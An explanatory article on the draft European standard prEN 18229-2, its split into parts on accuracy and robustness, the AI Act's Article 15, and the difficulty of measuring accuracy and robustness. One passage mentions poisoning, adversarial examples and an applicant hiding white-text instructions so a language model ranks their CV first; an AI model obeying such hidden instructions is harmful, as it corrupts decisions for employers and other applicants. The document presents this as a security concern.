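# prEN 18229-2: the draft EU standard on AI accuracy and robustness

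## What is prEN 18229-2, and where is its subject now?

prEN 18229-2 is the number of a draft European standard on artificial intelligence. In 2025 it stood for a document on accuracy and robustness, two properties that the European Union's AI Act requires of AI systems in sensitive uses. Accuracy means how well a system's outputs match the correct or intended ones, as measured by a stated metric. Robustness means how far the system keeps its performance under errors, faults, unusual inputs or changed conditions. In 2026 the number passed to a draft on transparency, and accuracy and robustness became two projects of their own, prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European Standard that the standards bodies have not adopted.

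### The law and the committee

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and places its heaviest technical requirements on high-risk AI systems, which are those whose uses the Act lists as risky for health, safety or fundamental rights. The lists cover AI in regulated products and in areas such as education, employment, critical infrastructure, biometrics, law enforcement and migration. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example.

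Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under Articles 9 to 15 the provider has to:

- manage risks over the system's whole life
- govern the data used to train and test it
- keep technical documentation
- build in automatic logging of events
- give the organisations that use the system adequate information about it
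- make human oversight possible
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The Act already applies in part. After amendments in 2026, it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

These articles set goals that engineers can't test directly, so the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology), to write the technical detail. Their members are national standards bodies. The sample of a related draft on iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists members from 34 countries: the 27 EU states and seven others, including Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Members adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard, so the same document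 appears as DIN EN 18229 in Germany, BS EN 18229 in Britain and SRPS EN 18229 in Serbia.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and had 35 more under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal. Experts join through their national bodies and draft the documents in working groups. Working Group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", is responsible for prEN 18229.

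Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 plenary, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, attends JTC 21 alongside consumer and small-business organisations. The newsletter is well informed because a JTC 21 task group reviews its contents, but it isn't an official committee statement. Commission officials also attend meetings to observe and comment, but the experts do the drafting.

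Outsiders see little of this work. Ongoing projects are confidential, and a draft normally becomes available only at the enquiry, when it goes to the national standards bodies for public comment and a vote. Even then it may cost money. DIN, the German standards body, sells one draft in the series from €105.20. In summer 2025 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in this process. The result, published on 27 November 2026, was a request that the Commission improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For accuracy and robustness, the public record therefore consists of titles, abstracts, registry dates and a few second-hand reports.

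### What following a harmonised standard does for a provider

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The request is a formal Commission decision, called a standardisation request, that sets the subjects and the deadline. The request for the AI Act is M/593. With its later amendment, it covers ten subjects, and the Commission lists accuracy and robustness separately among them.

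CEN and CENELEC draft the standard, put it through enquiry and publish it. Publication alone has no special effect under the AI Act. The Commission assesses whether the text reflects the legal requirements and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. From then on, a system that complies with the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

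If the provider of the software that ranks job applicants has followed a cited standard on accuracy, a national authority that suspects the software isn't accurate enough for the purpose can still rebut the presumption, but it has to show that the system falls short of the Act. Without the presumption, the provider would have to justify its metric, its test data and the error rate it accepted.

The presumption of conformity also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Each candidate harmonised standard must include an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. If a standard covered accuracy but not robustness, a provider who followed it would still have to demonstrate robustness some other way. This matters for Article 15 because its requirements are now spread over at least three documents. A different working group has always handled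 cybersecurity, the article's remaining subject, in a separate draft, prEN 18282.

Use of the standard is voluntary. Providers must comply with the Act, but they may choose their own methods and defend them. The Commission compares harmonised standards to its codes of practice, which are also voluntary tools for showing compliance, though only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. Many providers will probably prefer the standard once it exists, since they would otherwise have to defend each technical choice on their own.

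None of this applies yet to accuracy or robustness. A prEN gives no presumption of conformity. The sample on the iTeh page has a warning on its cover that the document is not a European Standard and may change without notice.

### From one framework to five parts

The project began as a single document, the "AI trustworthiness framework". DIN's project page for what is now Part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a start date of 9 April 2024 and the work item number JT021008, which CEN and CENELEC use to track the project. The document was meant to be a horizontal standard, covering all sectors and kinds of AI system, and to answer five of the Commission's ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

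JTC 21 declined to develop it jointly with ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, though they develop several other AI standards together. The reason was "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). A working draft went to national experts on 12 November 2024, with comments due by 10 December, one of its contributors wrote in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). StandICT.eu is an EU-supported programme that funds European experts to work on standards.

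The accuracy and robustness material seems to have been the weakest part. An undated appeal on the same site, StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, said the drafters were "urgently looking for experts" on those two subjects, but it made no such appeal for the other three.

In June 2025 ETUC reported that Working Group 4 would decide by the end of the month whether to split the framework. In its September edition, ETUC reported that the group had split it because of "different levels of progress on various aspects of trustworthiness". Logging, transparency and human oversight, which were further along, became Part 1, while accuracy and robustness became Part 2, prEN 18229-2, with the new work item JT021047. The split was presumably meant to let Part 1 go ahead without waiting for Part 2.

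The available records narrow the date only to mid-2025. DIN's first entry for Part 2 has a start date of 15 May 2025, the last day of a JTC 21 plenary in Norway and several weeks before the decision was due. DIN's later entry for the same work item has a start date of 9 September.

The description of the document also became shorter. The first abstract of Part 2 kept the language of the old framework, with "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. By November 2025 JTC 21 had approved a new scope, which ETUC printed: "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for the accuracy and robustness of AI systems". The new scope doesn't mention the method for adapting the requirements, and it is unclear whether the drafters dropped the method or only shortened the summary.

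The parts were then renumbered again, apparently in more than one step. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the Serbian standards body registered a Part 3 called "Transparency and human oversight" on 11 March 2026, so those two subjects had left Part 1 by then. In May, Part 1 went to enquiry as a document on logging alone. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet listed Part 2 as Transparency and Part 3 as Human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. (The sheet covers only "major" projects, so the gap doesn't prove that the work had stopped.) On 4 August 2026, DIN registered Part 4, Accuracy, and Part 5, Robustness, as separate projects.

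The series now looks like this. The last column gives the edition date of the draft on DIN's project pages.

| Number | Subject | Work item | Draft listed by DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | JT021008 | July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | JT021047 | January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | JT021056 | September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | JT021058 | none |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | JT021059 | none |

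There seems to be no published reason for the 2026 renumbering, and the registry entries record only new titles and dates. The most likely explanation is uneven progress, the reason the working group gave in 2025, because the three subjects that were ahead then are the three that have drafts now. Uneven progress would also explain why transparency and human oversight, which shared a part in March, were later separated. This is an inference from the order of events.

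### How to avoid the wrong document

The renumbering has left misleading entries in the public record. The worst is DIN's entry for 18229-2, which still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract that describes a document on "transparency of AI systems". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for the same number also has "Transparency" in the title. Anyone who orders the January 2027 draft from DIN to read about accuracy will almost certainly receive a text about transparency.

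JT021047 was the work item for accuracy and robustness in 2025, but it stayed with the number prEN 18229-2 when the subject changed. Searching by work item therefore doesn't help to find where accuracy and robustness are covered now.

ISS, the Serbian body, also still lists Part 2 with the old title and, in its case, the old abstract. Guidance from 2025 uses the old number throughout. For example, an earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité gives prEN 18229-2 as the accuracy and robustness standard, which was correct when the sheet came out. As late as December 2025, ETUC listed the document under the old title and expected its enquiry to open on 11 February 2026. A compliance guide that points to prEN 18229-2 for Article 15 is therefore using the 2025 numbering, and the subject is now in Parts 4 and 5.

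Other JTC 21 projects have accuracy in their titles and are easy to mistake for Part 4. prEN 18281 covers evaluation methods for "accurate computer vision systems", and ISO/IEC 23282 does the same for systems that process language. Each covers one family of technology, whereas Part 4 is horizontal, meaning it applies across technologies.

### Where Parts 2, 4 and 5 stand

Part 2, now on transparency, is close to public comment or has just reached it. DIN dates its editions later than their publication. It published the Part 3 draft on 7 August 2026 as the September edition, with comments open until 7 October. A January 2027 edition of Part 2 therefore suggests publication around December 2026. In Britain, BSI published its draft of Part 3 on 30 July 2026 but does not appear to have a public page for Part 2.

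Parts 4 and 5 are at a much earlier stage. DIN's entries for them list only a title, a start date, a work item and the responsible committees, with no abstract or draft. StandICT.eu has a public abstract for Part 4. According to the abstract, Part 4 provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy, as the other parts do for their subjects. It is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. Part 5 will probably do the same for robustness. On 28 October 2026 CEN-CENELEC published a news item on the AI Act standards under the headline "Final stretch before the publication", which is hard to reconcile with the state of these two entries.

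The drafters probably have an earlier text to work from. In December 2025 ETUC reported that JTC 21 was launching an internal ballot on the combined accuracy and robustness draft, and the Serbian registry lists a comment period on it that closed on 6 January 2026. Committee members have therefore very likely read and criticised a full text. How much of that text remains in Parts 4 and 5 is not public.

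## What does the standard have to specify?

Article 15 sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum error rate for a high-risk AI system or a cap on how far performance may drop when the input is poor. The standard has to fill this gap with steps that a provider can carry out and an authority can check. The full draft isn't public, so the best guides to its content are the law and the Commission's request.

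### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 sets the general duty that providers must design high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "appropriate". *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties it to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the same error rate could be acceptable in one use and too high in another. Because the duty covers the whole lifecycle, a good test result at launch isn't enough. Software that ranks job applicants well in its first year may do worse in its third, when job titles and CV formats have changed.

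Paragraph 2 concerns the Commission, which has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. A metric is a rule for scoring the system, such as the share of suitable applicants that the software puts on the shortlist. The level is the score, say 90%. Calling the product "highly accurate" doesn't meet this duty, but the paragraph doesn't specify which metric to use.

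Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The Act singles out problems caused by interaction with people or other systems, such as a recruiter entering the wrong job code or another database sending CVs with missing fields. "As resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate", but the text doesn't specify how much effort or cost it justifies.

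Under the same paragraph, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, meaning spare components or procedures that take over when something fails. Redundancy is optional and can include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system stop safely when it meets anomalies or leaves its predetermined boundaries. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, builds on this recital in its robustness guide, concluding that a system must be able to stop in a controlled way if its robustness can't be guaranteed. The ranking software could, for example, leave a CV unscored and pass it to a recruiter if it is in a language the provider never tested.

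The last part of paragraph 4 covers systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the ranking software learns from hiring decisions. Recruiters mostly interview the people at the top of its list, so nearly all hires come from that group, and those hires become new training data. If the software initially underrated applicants with career breaks, few of them will be hired, and the next version will probably underrate them too.

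It isn't obvious which systems "continue to learn". AESIA's guide includes both systems that learn automatically and systems that providers update in a planned way with newly collected data. On that reading, the rule on feedback loops would apply to a lot of ordinary commercial software.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls the robustness provisions vague because they set objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The description is fair, but it's hard to see what single threshold could have suited both exam grading and border control.

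### What the Commission asked for

The Commission has made the request twice, in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and in June 2025, to match the final law. Both versions define accuracy as the system's capability to perform its intended task. They warn against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is roughly the share of correct outputs and is only one possible metric.

Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, shows why the difference matters with the example of a cancer test that scores well on statistical accuracy but misses many patients who have the disease. Shrishak welcomed the Commission's definition but found the word "accuracy" misleading. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) suggests that "performance" would be a better name, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the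 AI Act* (2026) also reads the requirement in that wider sense. Part 4 of the series therefore covers more than its title, "Accuracy", suggests.

The two requests differ in how much they expect of providers. The annexes to the first, the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), asked for specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and enable providers to state their metrics and levels. Under the second, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the standard must require providers "to select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" the effectiveness of those metrics and levels. Providers also have to take account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They would have to show that the metric captures what matters in the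 system's use, as well as report a score.

The Commission wrote much less about robustness, so the drafters of Part 5 have less guidance than the drafters of Part 4. In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for specifications that consider the relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the system's interactions with its environment. In the one substantive sentence on robustness in its 2025 request, it told the drafters to cover all elements of Article 15(4). Those elements include redundancy and feedback loops, which the 2023 paragraph on robustness didn't mention, but the sentence doesn't define robustness or indicate how to measure it.

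The 2025 request also has general rules for every standard in the programme. Several of them limit what Parts 4 and 5 can look like:

- Where applicable, the standard must include testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria for compliance.
- It must offer at least a range of technical options that a provider can assess against the system's intended purpose.
- It must reflect the state of the art, which here means accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research.
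- Its annex must list any relevant legal requirements that it leaves uncovered.
- The standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must be coherent with one another, because Article 15(1) treats the three together.

The request also allows specifications for particular sectors, and for accuracy it calls for metrics specific to certain systems "where justified". Neither version of the request sets a numerical threshold or requires the drafters to set one.

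### What would make the standard usable?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, published its expectations in a 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's official position, but the drafters have good reason to take it seriously because the JRC supports the Commission in this work.

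The brief starts from the purpose of the Act, which requires standards to address risks to individuals. Existing international AI standards tend instead to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. A recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant may lose little if other good applicants remain, but the standard has to address the harm to the applicant, who loses a job.

The standard also has to contain requirements. The JRC points out that a document with only guidance and recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity. But it warns that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they are abstract or open-ended.

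The JRC accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants general requirements to ensure that the provider's own choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". These would include criteria for choosing metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, and rules on what evidence to keep. On robustness, it wants criteria for selecting protective measures and a description of the conditions under which providers must measure, monitor and report robustness.

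The JRC expects the standard to regulate how a provider sets the pass mark, but to let the provider choose the mark in most cases.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that this can work. They think the JRC wants requirements general enough for all sectors and precise enough for each use, which they call "a hardly feasible ambition". They would keep the horizontal standard for shared principles and terms, and add standards for particular domains. These would identify the relevant perturbations, the defined changes to a system's input or environment that testers use to check robustness.

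Their objection seems stronger for robustness than for accuracy. A general rule can require any provider to work out who suffers from each type of error and choose a metric accordingly. It is much harder to write a general rule from which both a hospital supplier and a recruitment firm can learn which disturbances to expect. The range of technical options in the 2025 request would help, if Part 5 provides it.

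### What is known about the draft itself

The fullest public description of the content dates from November 2024, when accuracy and robustness were still part of the single framework. A contributor to that working draft wrote on StandICT.eu that it set high-level horizontal requirements and served as an "entry point" to related standards. The contributor listed more detailed standards for data, logging, cybersecurity and accuracy, including two for accuracy that covered language and computer vision, but none for robustness.

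JTC 21 named the framework as one of five "foundational" standards in a September 2025 presentation to EU governments (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). Other standards on datasets, bias and computer vision would supplement these five. Three months later, AESIA also called prEN 18229-2 "foundational"; the draft then still covered accuracy and robustness. AESIA's guide gives detailed advice on robustness, but the advice is the agency's own and isn't evidence of what the draft contains.

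The abstract of Part 4 on StandICT.eu doesn't describe its clauses. There seems to be no published account of the clauses in either part, so nobody outside the committee can say which metrics or tests the clauses contain, or whether they contain any thresholds.

The published draft of Part 1, on logging, gives some idea of the likely form, because its scope has the same wording as the abstract of Part 4, with "logging" in place of "accuracy". The contents list in iTeh's sample of Part 1 starts with definitions and general principles, followed by requirements for identifying the events to log, continually reassessing that choice and implementing the logging. It then lists clauses on technical documentation and instructions for use, and the required Annex ZA. Part 1 relies on separate drafts for risk management and quality management.

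If a part on accuracy followed the same plan, it would tell providers how to identify suitable metrics, when to reconsider them, how to measure them and what to put in the instructions. This is an inference from a related document, and the drafters of Part 4 may have chosen a different plan.

### Which standards supply the technical detail

Horizontal requirements need more specific methods underneath them. Four standards or series are the most relevant:

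- ISO/IEC 4213 covers how to measure performance in classification, where a system sorts inputs into categories, and in related tasks. *Making digital regulation work* notes that JRC researchers had identified it as useful for the Act, but that CEN and CENELEC hadn't mentioned it in their plans by early 2025.
- ISO/IEC 23282, on language systems, would be relevant to software that reads CVs.
- prEN 18281 covers computer vision. According to the abstract on DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page, it defines evaluation methods, explains how to select and interpret them, and sets requirements for implementing the metrics. The draft went to enquiry in March 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
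- The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI.

Part 1 of the 24029 series, which CEN-CENELEC (2023) adopted as a European technical report, surveys statistical methods, formal methods (mathematical proofs) and empirical methods such as field trials. Part 2 explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove that a network has a given robustness property, according to the scope on Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* page. Part 3, ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, does the same for statistical methods.

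These documents don't give providers a complete answer on robustness. A technical report contains no requirements, and Tamponi and colleagues noted in November 2025 that Part 2 was not yet a European standard. The series also leaves out systems that don't use neural networks, such as ranking software that counts matching keywords. *Making digital regulation work* concludes that providers would need further guidance on practical metrics, thresholds and methods for specific uses.

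Parts 4 and 5 can't close these gaps just by referring to other standards, because under the 2025 request, a clause that only refers to another standard can't be counted as covering the legal requirements that standard addresses. Part 4 therefore needs substantive requirements of its own if it is to give a presumption of conformity for accuracy.

### Why deliberate attacks belong to another draft

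AI researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to attacks as well as to accidents. The Act separates the two. Article 15(5) covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It names several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components
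- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks

The 2025 request assigns Article 15(5) to the cybersecurity standard, now prEN 18282, and Article 15(4) to the robustness standard. This leaves prEN 18229-2 to cover unintentional problems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, so new images differ from those in the training data.

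In the ranking software, a badly scanned CV is a robustness problem. If an applicant uses white text to hide an instruction telling a language model to rank their CV first, that is probably a cybersecurity problem, because the applicant is trying to manipulate the output. Both problems could have the same effect on the ranking, and a provider might use similar tests and safeguards for them. The JRC therefore wants the cybersecurity and robustness standards to refer to each other. Otherwise, a provider could follow one and wrongly assume it had dealt with both problems.

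### What this would mean for a hiring system

The rules for recruitment software and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recruitment system, which extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numerical form, scores each applicant against the job and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

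Article 15 and the 2025 request imply roughly the following work for the provider. The details are illustrative because the standard's clauses aren't public.

- Choose what counts as a correct ranking, for instance agreement with experienced recruiters or later success in the job. Then choose metrics that reveal the harmful errors, especially the rejection of suitable applicants, and set a minimum level with reasons. For robustness, decide which disturbances the software must withstand, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and when it should stop and hand over to a person.
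- Test the software on applications that were not in the training data, across the kinds of job it will serve. Repeat the tests with missing fields, unusual layouts and small changes of wording. (AESIA's guide does something similar for software that detects false reports, by changing 5% of the words at random.) Check that the handover to a person works.
- Declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. It would be sensible to add the languages and types of job that the tests covered, so that an employer can tell whether the figures apply to its own vacancies.
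- Monitor whether performance holds up as applicants and jobs change. If the software learns from hiring decisions, check whether its earlier rankings are distorting the new data, and correct for it.

The work is harder when the scoring relies on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider of the hiring system remains responsible for compliance, even if the developer discloses little about the model. The provider can still test the complete system from the outside, but it may be unable to explain a failure and would need to repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

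## Why are accuracy and robustness hard to measure?

To measure accuracy, a provider runs the system on a test set, which contains cases that were not used in training and for which the provider has the correct answers. The provider can easily count the errors, but it is harder to decide which errors matter most, whether the cases resemble real use and whether the "correct" answers are right. To measure robustness, the provider has to answer these questions again for each change in conditions that the system might encounter.

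### One system, five scores

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well.

Suppose a system examines 10,000 images of moles, 100 of which show melanoma. It finds 80 of the melanomas (true positives, TP) and misses 20 (false negatives, FN). It raises 396 false alarms (false positives, FP) and correctly clears the other 9,504 moles (true negatives, TN).

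| Score | Formula | This system | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rate | (TP + TN) / all cases | 95.8% | 99% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16.8% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | 88% | 50% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 27.8% | 0% |

The Commission calls the accuracy rate "statistical accuracy". Recall is the share of melanomas that the system finds, and precision is the share of the moles it flags that are melanomas. The program that never finds a melanoma scores highest on the accuracy rate, because 99% of the moles are harmless. A provider could truthfully declare a figure anywhere from 17% to 96% for the first system, depending on the metric.

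The right metric depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. If the two count equally, the system, with 416 errors, does worse than always answering "no", which makes 100. The system is better only if one missed melanoma counts for about five false alarms or more. Most people would probably put the figure far higher, but testing can't determine it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service is ethically controversial.

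In its accuracy guide, AESIA (2025) tells providers to choose metrics based on the system's purpose and the risks they have identified. It also recommends comparing the system with a trivial baseline, such as always giving the most common answer, as long as that isn't the only comparison. In one example, about software that sorts reports made to the police into true and false, AESIA uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But in its robustness guide, AESIA warns that this metric may be inadequate when one class is much rarer than the other. If false reports are rare, it is therefore unclear from the two guides which metric a provider should use for this software.

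### What a score leaves uncertain

The 80% recall in the example is based on only 100 melanomas, so chance can noticeably affect the result. The 95% interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 71% to 87%, and the other 9,900 images do not narrow it. To narrow it to about two percentage points either side of the result, the provider would need some 1,500 melanomas, or around 150,000 images with the same proportion of melanomas.

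This assumes that the images are independent. If several come from the same patient, the effective sample is smaller. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to divide the data by patient, so that the test measures how well the system performs on new patients.

Wrong labels can distort a measurement more than a small sample does. Suppose the labellers got a random 1% of the images wrong. About 99 harmless moles would then be labelled "melanoma", as many as the real melanomas with correct labels. The system would rightly clear most of those moles, and each one it cleared would count as a miss. Its measured recall would fall from 80% to about 42%, although the system hadn't changed. In hiring there may be no correct label, because experienced recruiters disagree and rejected applicants never get to do the job.

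An average can also hide differences between groups. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the degree of accuracy for the specific groups the system is intended to be used on. Suppose 20 of the 100 melanoma patients have dark skin, and the system finds 12 of their melanomas and 68 of the other 80. Recall is then 60% for one group and 85% for the other. The 60% has an interval of roughly 39% to 78%, so the provider would know there is probably a gap but not how large it is. The problem gets worse for combinations of characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity, because a test set can have the right share of each and still contain almost nobody with a particular combination.

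A system's accuracy can change after release because the world changes. AESIA distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when a clinic buys a new camera. In model drift, the right answer for the same input changes, for example when an employer starts to want different skills for the same job title. Even a change in how common a disease is can alter a declared score. If melanoma became half as common and the system behaved exactly as before, its precision would drop from 16.8% to about 9%.

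The provider needs to know the correct answers for cases from real use to notice drift. In AESIA's police example, the provider assumes that drift will occur, and officers can record the true outcome when the software has made a mistake. Recruitment software is harder to monitor because employers rarely learn anything more about the people they turned down.

Then someone has to decide whether the score is good enough. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a think-tank report, proposes that a system should be at least as accurate as the average human doing the task, or as a better non-AI system if one is in common use. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't settle every case. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think that a system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while a lower level may be enough for one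 that only supplements visits to a family doctor. Sample size matters too. If dermatologists found 75% of melanomas, a measured recall of 80% with an interval of 71% to 87% wouldn't be enough to show that the system was better.

### Robustness around a single input

The most precise definition of robustness concerns one input at a time. A system f is locally robust at an input x₀ if every input x within a permitted distance ε of x₀ gives the same output, f(x) = f(x₀). In AESIA's example, a classifier that correctly labels a picture "a car" has to give the same label when someone rotates the picture by 5 degrees.

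The definition covers stability and not correctness, so the program that always answers "no melanoma" is locally robust at every input and for any distance. A robustness figure therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

There are two main ways to check the property. One is sampling, which means trying many inputs near x₀ and looking for changes in the output. Sampling works on any system the tester can run, but it can miss failures. If one nearby input in 1,000 causes an error, a test of 1,000 random neighbours has a 37% chance of finding no errors. Real conditions also aren't random, so a failure that is rare in random tests may occur every day with a common type of scanner.

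The other way is formal proof. Some methods translate each calculation in a neural network into a mathematical constraint, and a solver program then searches for any input in the region that breaks the property. This can give an exact answer, but it takes a great deal of computation for large networks. Faster methods enclose the permitted inputs in a simple geometric shape, such as a box, and calculate a range that contains all the possible outputs. Because this range can be wider than the true one, these methods sometimes fail to prove a property that holds.

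A proof of robustness holds only for the range of inputs it covers. A network proven stable for rotations of up to 5 degrees may fail at 6 degrees, or in fog. AESIA also points out that a proof can fail to hold if it ignores the rounding errors of the computer that runs the network. It would like providers to verify global robustness too, which means guarantees over the whole valid range of inputs. This is difficult for images because a single pixel has no meaning by itself, so its valid range is hard to state.

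For text, even "distance" is hard to define. AESIA's robustness guide works through a test for the police software. The main danger is that a small change in wording could make the software classify a true report as false. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each using a broad list of Spanish words, and checks how much the classifications change.

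The test takes little effort to run and repeat, and it would catch a system that reacts too strongly to single keywords. But it changes ten words in a 200-word report and tries only a few of the enormous number of possible versions. Some random changes will produce nonsense that nobody would write, and others, such as removing the word "not", may change the correct classification. The example also gives no pass mark, so it is unclear how many changed classifications would be too many.

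### Robustness of what, and to what?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi and colleagues argue that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which perturbations the system should withstand, and in which environment, so anyone who claims robustness has to specify all three. The relevant aspect of performance varies with the use. For a filter that picks out videos suitable for children, precision matters most, because showing one harmful video is worse than leaving out several harmless ones. For software that detects shoplifters, a shop may prefer high recall and accept false alarms.

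The relevant perturbations depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. Images, for example, can be blurred or noisy, while text can contain typing errors or changes of style.

Their main evidence is a comparison of two published medical studies. Both tested the same general type of neural network on images and compared the area under the ROC curve before and after a perturbation. In the kidney cancer study, the researchers attacked the network with six kinds of deliberately manipulated image, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, the researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A provider that copied the test less suited to its own system would have learned little about that system's robustness.

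The comparison is less relevant to Part 5 because the kidney study concerns deliberate attacks, which the Act assigns to the cybersecurity standard. Much of the contrast is therefore between two standards, not between two uses of the same one. But the argument holds without this comparison, because scanner models and radiation doses differ between hospitals even when there is no attacker, and a recruitment firm has no equivalent of either.

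Accuracy and robustness are harder to measure for AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that accuracy suits agents poorly because it presupposes a fixed standard for comparison, and that robustness suits them better. The advantage seems limited, since measuring a drop in performance still requires a measure of performance. AESIA's guide offers one possible measure, "reachability", meaning whether a system acting step by step will reach a set of goals or avoid a set of failures, but someone still has to define those goals and failures.

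### Could an assessor reach a verdict?

Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system in which each domain standard would list the relevant perturbations, their causes and suitable countermeasures. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose new methods for it.

In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. There are good reasons for this. Even CERRE, which wants standards for individual risk domains, accepts that they could fragment the rules. It also warns that overly strict thresholds would block useful systems and that lenient ones would weaken protection. A new kind of use might have no sector standard at all. Deciding how many missed melanomas are acceptable also requires a value judgement, and European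 standards bodies usually avoid such judgements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore expect the accuracy standard to regulate mainly the provider's procedure.

Such a procedure is enough only if an assessor could use it to fail someone. The assessor is usually the provider itself, and otherwise an independent body or a national authority. If the rule is only to "choose appropriate metrics and document the reasons", almost any well-written file will pass.

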